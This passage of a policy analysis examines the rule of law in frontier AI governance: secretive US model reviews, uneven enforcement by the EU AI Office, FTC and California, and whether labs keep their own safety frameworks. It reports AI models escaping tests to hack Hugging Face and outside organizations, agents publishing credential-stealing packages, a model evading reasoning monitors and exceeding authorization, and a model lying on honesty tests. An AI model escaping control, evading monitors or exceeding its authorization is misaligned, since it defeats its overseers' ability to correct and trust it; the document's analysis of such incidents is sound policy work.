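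It is less clear that officials broke the order. Section 3(c) provides only that section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing. Commerce restricted Anthropic under export law, and officials asked OpenAI for a favor, so they claimed no authority from section 3 for either step. The Center for American Progress nonetheless calls their actions "a stark contradiction" of the clause. Fuller's principle is broader than the order's text because it concerns the rules as officials announce them. A developer who read the order and the White House's post in early June would have expected to choose its own launch date, but OpenAI could not.

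### Which principles each feature strains

The lack of congruence has attracted most of the criticism, but other features of the review do as badly on Fuller's other principles.

| Feature of the review | Principle under strain | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Classified hacking tests | Publicity | Slight, provided that developers learn their own results |
| Classified threshold for coverage | Publicity | Moderate, because developers can ask about a model but cannot plan around the line |
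| No clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" | Clarity | Serious, because officials could cover or spare almost any leading closed model |
| Unpublished framework | Publicity | Serious, because outsiders cannot check whether officials follow it |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 before the framework existed | Generality and congruence | Serious, because there was no rule to apply and officials had described the scheme as voluntary |
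| Partner lists without published criteria | Generality | Serious, because each choice may be ad hoc |
| No single office in charge | Congruence | Moderate, because different officials may read the same rule differently |

Most of the serious problems are unrelated to the secrecy of the tests, so officials could fix them without giving hackers useful information.

### Keeping the tests secret and the rules public

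A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would keep the tests classified but add a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The screen could be quite general, such as any closed model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help. Hackers would learn nothing from that, since Anthropic has already said publicly that Mythos can do something close to it.

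Nuclear regulation works in much the same way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel, who may be well trained and have help from an insider. It keeps the details from the public but gives them to the companies that run the plants. Protesters can therefore argue that the standard is too low, and operators cannot claim that they did not know the standard.

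US screening of foreign investment offers a model for deadlines and court review. A federal committee, CFIUS, examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, often using classified evidence. Its procedure is public, and the law gives it 45 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, after which the president normally has 15 days to decide. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Ralls sued, and in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could withhold classified evidence but owed Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Companies in Ralls's position now learn more about the case against them.

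A similar statute for AI would need shorter deadlines, because 105 days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few weeks or months. It would also have to settle what happens when officials miss a deadline. Letting the developer release its model would mean that an overworked agency lets dangerous models through, while making the developer wait would let officials block a model by doing nothing. Automatic release with a power to issue a short emergency order seems the better compromise, since officials would then have to give a reason for any delay. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, with their written findings and hearings, would provide most of this for imminent catastrophic risks, but not for routinely choosing trusted partners.

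The partner lists need a smaller change. Officials could publish the kinds of organization that qualify, such as hospitals, utilities and the maintainers of widely used software, and let anyone who fits apply. They could keep partners' names confidential and still tell rejected applicants why. Protect Democracy says independent software developers have no apparent way to become partners. With this change, they would at least know where to apply.

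Court review would be a limited check because, as Fuller noticed, it depends on somebody being willing and able to sue. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon, but only after it had lost business across the government. A lab that needs officials' goodwill for its next model will usually accept a 13-day delay without suing. Those with more reason to complain, such as the excluded security firm or the lab left out of the briefing, cannot sue over a decision they don't know about, made under a rule they have never seen.

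## Uneven enforcement against large and small companies

Officials can publish a rule and still enforce it against only some of the companies that break it. In AI, some people complain that regulators pursue small firms while the largest ones can afford to break the rules, and others complain that regulators go after famous companies because those cases make headlines. Each side can cite real cases, but almost nobody knows how many companies of each size broke the rules.

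### Why enforcement is uneven

Suppose ten developers report safety incidents late and the state fines only two, both small. If the state chose them because their incidents were the most dangerous, that is risk-based enforcement, which respects congruence because the reason comes from the purpose of the rule. If the state had only one lawyer free, who took the two cases that looked easiest to win, the cause is a lack of capacity. If the state chose them because their founders had criticized the attorney general, that is selective enforcement, which means applying a rule to some violators and not to similar ones without a reason the rule supports. The public could not tell from the fines alone which explanation was true.

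A regulator's lack of capacity can favour large companies over small ones. In 2019 the US Internal Revenue Service told Congress that it audited so many low-income taxpayers because junior staff could do those audits by post, while rich people's returns took many hours of work by senior auditors, whom the agency was losing. A small AI regulator has a similar incentive to pursue easier cases. A start-up that exaggerated its product's accuracy will probably settle within months, whereas a leading lab can send dozens of lawyers and engineers to argue about what a test result means. The regulator could end up pursuing mostly small cases even though nobody decided to spare the large firms.

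### What the courts require

American courts make selective enforcement very hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing federal crack cocaine charges in California argued that prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases that the public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and required proof of both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. To show the effect, the defendants had to identify people of another race in a similar position whom prosecutors had not charged. They needed some evidence that such people existed even to see the government's files.

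An AI developer would struggle to meet that standard in California. If the state sued it for a late incident report, it would have to show that rivals had reported just as late without being sued, but SB 53 keeps those reports confidential. A claim of unequal treatment based on size would also be weaker than one based on race, since courts accept almost any sensible reason for treating large and small companies differently.

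Someone who thinks a company was treated too leniently has even less chance in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose it had never approved. The agency declined, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion and provided meaningful standards for doing so. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion*, was that such a decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to seek an indictment.

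This deference has limits. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a law review article, notes that the Court has suggested agencies may not adopt policies that abandon enforcement altogether. But it also describes how the Court has restricted who may sue over government inaction. A rival lab therefore could not force a federal agency to open a case against OpenAI, and only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53.

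The courts' restraint is reasonable, because a judge sees only one case out of the agency's whole caseload. But it means most of the evidence about uneven enforcement has to come from the agencies' own records.

### Fines and lawsuits by company size

The longest enforcement record comes from European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies of every size since May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By March 2025, the law firm CMS had counted 2,245 fines worth about €5.65 billion. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the big American technology companies, had by then fined Meta and its subsidiaries about ten times, for roughly €2.85 billion, or about half of the total.

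The Austrian privacy group noyb calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that only 1.3% of cases before national data protection authorities ended in a fine. noyb files many complaints and wants tougher enforcement, and a case can end well without a fine if the company fixes the problem. Even so, the figure suggests that a company of any size will probably avoid a fine.

The largest GDPR fines are well below the legal maximum, which for large companies is 4% of annual turnover. Meta's biggest, €1.2 billion in May 2023, was about 1.1% of its revenue for the previous year. By contrast, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, a small American company that sells facial recognition, more than €90 million in all, probably far more than 4% of its turnover. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, ignored the fines and called the Dutch one unenforceable.

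In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases together, all against small firms:

- DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000.
- Three businesses had sold online stores with false promises of income from AI, and their operators settled.
- Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, accepted an order to stop offering that service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, concluding that its original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

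The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023 with a 20-page demand for records. More than two years later, it had brought no public case.

The small firms' claims were much easier to check, which helps explain what looks like a double standard. The FTC had to judge whether a robot lawyer performed like a lawyer, whereas its questions to OpenAI covered how the company trained its models and handled personal data. The agency has also acted against large companies over AI. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its handling of children's Alexa recordings. The Rytr reversal had more to do with a change of administration than with the company's size.

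State attorneys general have concentrated on a larger company, OpenAI. Eight of them sued it on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. Texas treated a small company more gently in 2024, when Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals, settled a dispute over its accuracy claims without paying a penalty. The difference could reflect hostility to OpenAI, but risk alone could explain it, because ChatGPT has far more users, including children, and the states allege much graver harm.

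### The EU's first months of enforcement

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Employees, members of the public and companies that build on other firms' models can report suspected breaches through confidential channels (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

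On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative before August. Asking companies across the industry basic questions, and asking the developers of the riskiest models more, is a good example of risk-based enforcement.

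The Office then narrowed its attention to OpenAI, whose models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organizations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In a second round of questions in November, the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

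On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not found either company in breach or fined anyone (Huang, 2026, in Taiwan's yam News).

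Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Huang reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have used its first big case to pursue the two companies with the best-known incidents under a rule that did not cover them.

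The companies' position has an American precedent. David Wayte refused to register for the military draft in the early 1980s and wrote to the government to say so. The government prosecuted only people who had reported themselves or whom others had reported. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this passive policy in *Wayte v. United States* (1985) even though it put people who reported themselves at greater risk of prosecution, partly because the government had also left many of them alone.

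OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. But it did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suggests that the Office promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring them rather than punishing them.

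Borak lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the follow-up requests. Meta's incident may have been less serious, or the Office may be asking about it privately.

### Trust for companies that sign

The European Commission has said it will treat companies that sign the Code of Practice differently from those that do not. Its *General FAQ* on the code says that signatories benefit from "increased trust" and that officials will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

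The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and some much smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The list also omitted leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

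The criterion is public and any provider can meet it, so this is not selective enforcement. The reason also fits the rule, because officials know less about how a non-signatory such as Meta complies and therefore have more to ask. The word "trust" is harder to defend, because a signature is only a promise. A company that signs and then neglects its safety work deserves no more trust than one that refused to sign and did the work anyway. The promise of more trust also puts some pressure on companies to join a nominally voluntary code, though the pressure is milder than in the American review of new models, and the Commission has published its terms.

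So far, signing has not protected companies from scrutiny. The first two to face a possible formal investigation had both signed in full.

The Office's size may explain its choice of cases better than its policy on trust does. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is little more than one person for each company that received the August requests. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In the later newsletter, Uuk describes an open letter from several civil-society groups and researchers urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' declarations about their computing power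 and test results. An office that can manage only a few deep inquiries is likely to begin with the best-known incidents.

### California's first year

California has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since 1 January 2026 but does not appear to have brought a case in the law's first eleven months. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. In August, a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported. The attorney general can investigate for months without announcing it, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the office is inactive.

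LawAI points out that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The summaries that large developers send the state about their internal models cover only the assessments they choose to carry out, so a company that tests less can report less.

Officials may also have trouble showing that the law applies. Public information does not show whether the internal OpenAI model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack used more than 10^26 operations, and if it did not, SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model. LawAI would make the reporting duty depend on the developer rather than the size of the model. It would also let the office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and require developers to preserve evidence for five years. California's Department of Justice already has general powers to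 investigate, but LawAI thinks the state needs powers designed for AI incidents.

The Carnegie study by Ziosi and others, published in November, supports the law's "trust but verify" approach but raises similar doubts about the state's capacity. The state has so far had to rely much more on trust than on verification, and the study concludes that California must strengthen how it evaluates and assesses models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

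Any case California brings will be against a large company, because the law sets no fine for smaller developers. The legislature made that choice openly, so a record of only large defendants would not be evidence of selective enforcement.

### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, whatever the company's revenue. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, explains. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the maximums compare as follows:

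| Yearly revenue | SB 53, one violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | About $17 million (3.5%) |
| $5 billion | $1 million (0.02%) | $150 million (3%) |
| $50 billion | $1 million (0.002%) | $1.5 billion (3%) |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The state would have to prove 1,500 violations to match the EU's maximum fine for that company, $1.5 billion. A court might count each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, in which case 100 days would cost the company up to $100 million, or 0.2% of its annual revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue could pay the same percentage for a single violation.

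Gary Becker's "Crime and Punishment" (1968) argues that a penalty deters people when its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what they gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer can release a model a week early by skipping some of the tests it promised, which adds 2% to its revenue for that week. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the gain is about $19 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 1.3%.

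For a company with $500 million in revenue, the early release is worth about $190,000. The California fine would deter that company if its chance of paying were above 19%. The same fine is therefore a real threat to the smallest companies it covers but almost no threat to the largest. New York's $3 million fine for repeated violations barely changes this.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, as the GDPR record shows, so a breach is unlikely to bring the EU's full 3%. Developers that break the rules also risk more than fines. A lawsuit can frighten customers, and an order to withdraw a model could cost far more than any fine in the table. But SB 53 gives California no power to order a withdrawal, so the state relies more on fines, which are least able to deter the companies that worry legislators most.

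### Which complaint is right?

The complaint that large firms escape enforcement is most convincing when it concerns penalties. The size of GDPR fines, the state lawsuits and the EU's focus on two companies give some support to the opposite complaint, that officials target large firms, but a list of fines cannot prove either one.

Judging whether a regulator is harder on large or small companies requires knowing how many of each broke the rules. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 small firms and ten large ones, and fines 20 of the small firms and two of the large. The number of fines suggests that it is harder on small firms, but it has fined 2% of small firms and 20% of large ones, which suggests the opposite. If 40 small firms and all ten large ones broke the rules, the regulator fined half of the small offenders and only a fifth of the large ones, so it was harder on small firms.

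Comparing enforcement against large and small companies requires knowing how many of each broke the rules, and that is usually unknown. Regulators learn about breaches mainly from complaints, journalists and the companies themselves, and they hear more about famous firms from all three. Tax authorities address this problem by auditing some people at random, which is how the IRS estimates unpaid tax. An AI regulator could do the same for duties that cover many companies, such as the EU's required summaries of training data. For every case, including those it dropped, it would also need to publish the company's approximate revenue, how the breach came to light, why the case ended, and any fine as a share of revenue.

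Random audits would do little to detect uneven enforcement against frontier developers, because there are too few developers. If six companies are covered, one extra case can reverse an apparent pattern. The best evidence would be the regulator's reasons for pursuing one company and not another. EU competition law already requires something similar. Since *Automec v Commission* (1992), the European Commission has been free to turn down a complaint to concentrate on more important ones, but it must tell the complainant why.

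On present evidence, limited capacity and differences in risk explain most of the unevenness better than favoritism or hostility. The EU sent its first questions to the whole industry, and the companies it later singled out had serious incidents. The explanation is weakest for Meta, and the Commission could clear this up by briefly stating how it chose which companies to question further. But it has been reluctant to publish even basic facts. Huang reports that Regnier declined in November to tell journalists how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had reported.

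## Whether frontier developers follow their own rules

Because regulators see only part of what happens inside a frontier lab, much of the protection against a dangerous model depends on rules that developers write for themselves. Companies have sometimes followed these rules even when doing so hurt them. They have also rewritten or reinterpreted the rules, sometimes close to a release.

### One company in every role

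Fuller's principle of congruence assumes that officials and citizens are different people. With a safety framework, a single company writes the rule, interprets it and judges whether it has complied. Congruence still matters because other people rely on these frameworks. Governments accepted the Seoul pledges in 2024, when they had very little frontier AI law of their own, and employees and customers use frameworks to decide whether to trust a company.

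Companies' interpretation of their own rules causes the most trouble. Someone who thinks an official has misread a statute can challenge that reading in court, but nobody can appeal a company's reading of its own policy. The company also chooses its reading knowing which one would delay its next product.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and forbids materially misleading statements about doing so. The attorney general, and eventually a court, can decide what the company's words mean. But the company still writes them, and it can change them at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so for up to a month the public may be judging a release by a rule that the company has already replaced.

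### What a safety framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies and traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023. Most of these policies promise that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will apply certain safeguards or hold the model back.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research) and sets two levels, High and Critical, for each. A model's hacking ability is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

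At the High level, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee decides whether the model has crossed a level, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Top management can reject the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee. No outsider has to agree at any stage. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version better organized than the old one, but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

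OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the change, ensure that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

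The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk. Suppose one unguarded model, from any company, would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 3%, and a second would raise it only to 3.2%. A careful company's strict safeguards would prevent two percentage points of risk if no rival had released an unguarded model, but only 0.2 points if one had. The safeguards would burden the company equally in both cases.

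The argument weakens when several companies use it. Each can point to the damage already done and needs to stay only slightly safer than the worst competitor, so the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The second model also adds more risk if officials shut down the first, because attackers would then switch to it. Still, a clause announced in advance is better for congruence than an absolute promise that the company breaks under pressure, because outsiders know what might release the company from its promise.

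### How the companies have changed their rules

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a severe risk and called for tests on versions of a model that staff had fine-tuned for misuse. The 2025 revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed broader remedies. It mentions testing fine-tuned versions only if the company plans to release a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the list of changes left out this change to testing. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the new version as having a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for minimizing them.

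The framework faced its hardest test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring the model's internal activity on every token, or small piece of text, which required about 20% extra computation. The model that escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July did not have this monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities.

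OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. The pause is good evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI, although the company also linked the pause to the Hugging Face attack.

The timing was less reassuring. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule that level out, and explained that most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The timing was probably not a breach, because OpenAI had only said it expected to update the framework first and had not promised to. But the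 2025 framework contained no Critical standard, so OpenAI set the standard and judged Astra against it within the same few weeks.

OpenAI did hold back a later Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). It is harder to tell how strong the company's internal checks are. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, doubts that the nonprofit overseeing OpenAI is exercising enough independent control.

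Anthropic made the biggest change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready, but Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Gallagher gives the company's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's newsletter. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

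Karnofsky makes a serious point that people running a test have a reason to hope for a particular answer if the result could lose their company its place in the market. But Anthropic could have relieved that pressure by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Dropping the pause made it easier to run the tests honestly, but it also reduced the effect of their results.

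Anthropic's change did not violate congruence, since the policy allowed amendments and the company published the new version. A company can therefore satisfy congruence while its rules offer less and less protection. Fuller's principle of constancy is more relevant, because outsiders can't rely on a promise that a company drops once it becomes burdensome to keep.

At Google, the disputes have been about which releases count as new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published no safety report for about three weeks, explaining that the release was experimental. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the earlier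 evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been using that model. If so, the public could not see the relevant evaluations for that week.

In August 2025, xAI announced that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding.

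### Scoring companies against their pledges

These episodes might give a misleading picture, because people notice broken promises more than kept ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), provides a more systematic check. Sixteen companies signed eight commitments between 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as outside testing and labeling AI-generated content. The paper turns the commitments into a detailed rubric and scores each company on its public disclosures. The average was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven of the companies scored zero.

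The rubric measures whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its word. This is reasonable for public commitments, but it probably understates how many companies kept their pledges. A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its models, since good security teams rarely publish their methods.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the content of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could fully follow the lowest-scoring framework and still manage its risks badly.

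The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both questions. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
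| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, some by adding conditions about what competitors do. The institute's reviewers accused them of "moving goalpost". The grades it gave the companies are less informative than this finding, because each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence and the overall grade includes matters such as military contracts. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and at least two of the reviewers lead advocacy groups. Still, Anthropic ranked first overall only months after dropping its pause commitment, so the panel was not grading on that alone.

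All three studies relied largely on what companies chose to disclose. METR had more information when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' or users' intentions. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

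METR's findings suggest that scores based on public documents can be too high. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see those examples.

### OpenAI and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that publishes Gallagher's newsletter, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. The first dispute, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model going rogue, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording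 was "ambiguous" and that it needed these safeguards only for models that could also operate alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's table of hacking levels mentions long-range autonomy only in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the safeguards requires protection against a misaligned model "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible, since a lawyer could argue that the first column limits the second, but the company could easily have written that condition into the safeguards if it had meant it. OpenAI has another possible defence, because the safeguard applies to large-scale use by its own staff and not to the public release.

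The second dispute is about a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 as its official framework under SB 53. It covers the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It defines three risk tiers for each except manipulation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's complaint in September. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had assigned no tiers to any of them. The group counted at least three violations.

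OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

OpenAI's text leaves it some discretion. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" at launch, which does not strictly commit it to publishing the tiers. It also described its approach to manipulation as exploratory. For hacking, readers can work out the tier themselves, because Tier 3 is defined almost identically to Critical, and OpenAI had announced that Astra met the definition of Critical.

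The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. OpenAI also wrote, with no qualification, that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. Either it did this for Astra, and so had a loss-of-control tier it could have published in a sentence, or it seems to have broken its framework. SB 53 separately requires developers to summarize in their transparency reports the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, along with the results.

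In its safety overview on release day, OpenAI reported that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning when testers told it to, though it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. The ability to reliably evade detection, including that kind of monitoring, is part of the definition of Tier 2 for loss of control. OpenAI did not say whether Astra had reached Tier 2.

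Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably violated the spirit of its framework and may have violated its terms. Internal records would show whether it violated the terms, but only the state can demand them. After the February complaint, the attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects, which the law firm O'Melveny lists as industry standards, tests for catastrophic abilities, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance. The developer has to explain its approach to each, but the approach can be weak. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of developers under the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." That is slightly too strong, since they can't choose which subjects to cover. The advocacy group ARI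 complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate.

Holding developers to their own rules rewards them for promising less. Suppose one company promises ten safety tests before each release and runs nine, while another promises three and runs three. The first has tested its model three times as much, but only the first has violated SB 53. It now has a reason to promise fewer tests, or to promise "appropriate" tests instead of a specific number.

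Two leading developers now separate what they promise the state from what they promise the public. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, apart from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher criticizes it for defining risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI followed in May 2026, and its two documents differ in important ways:

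| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
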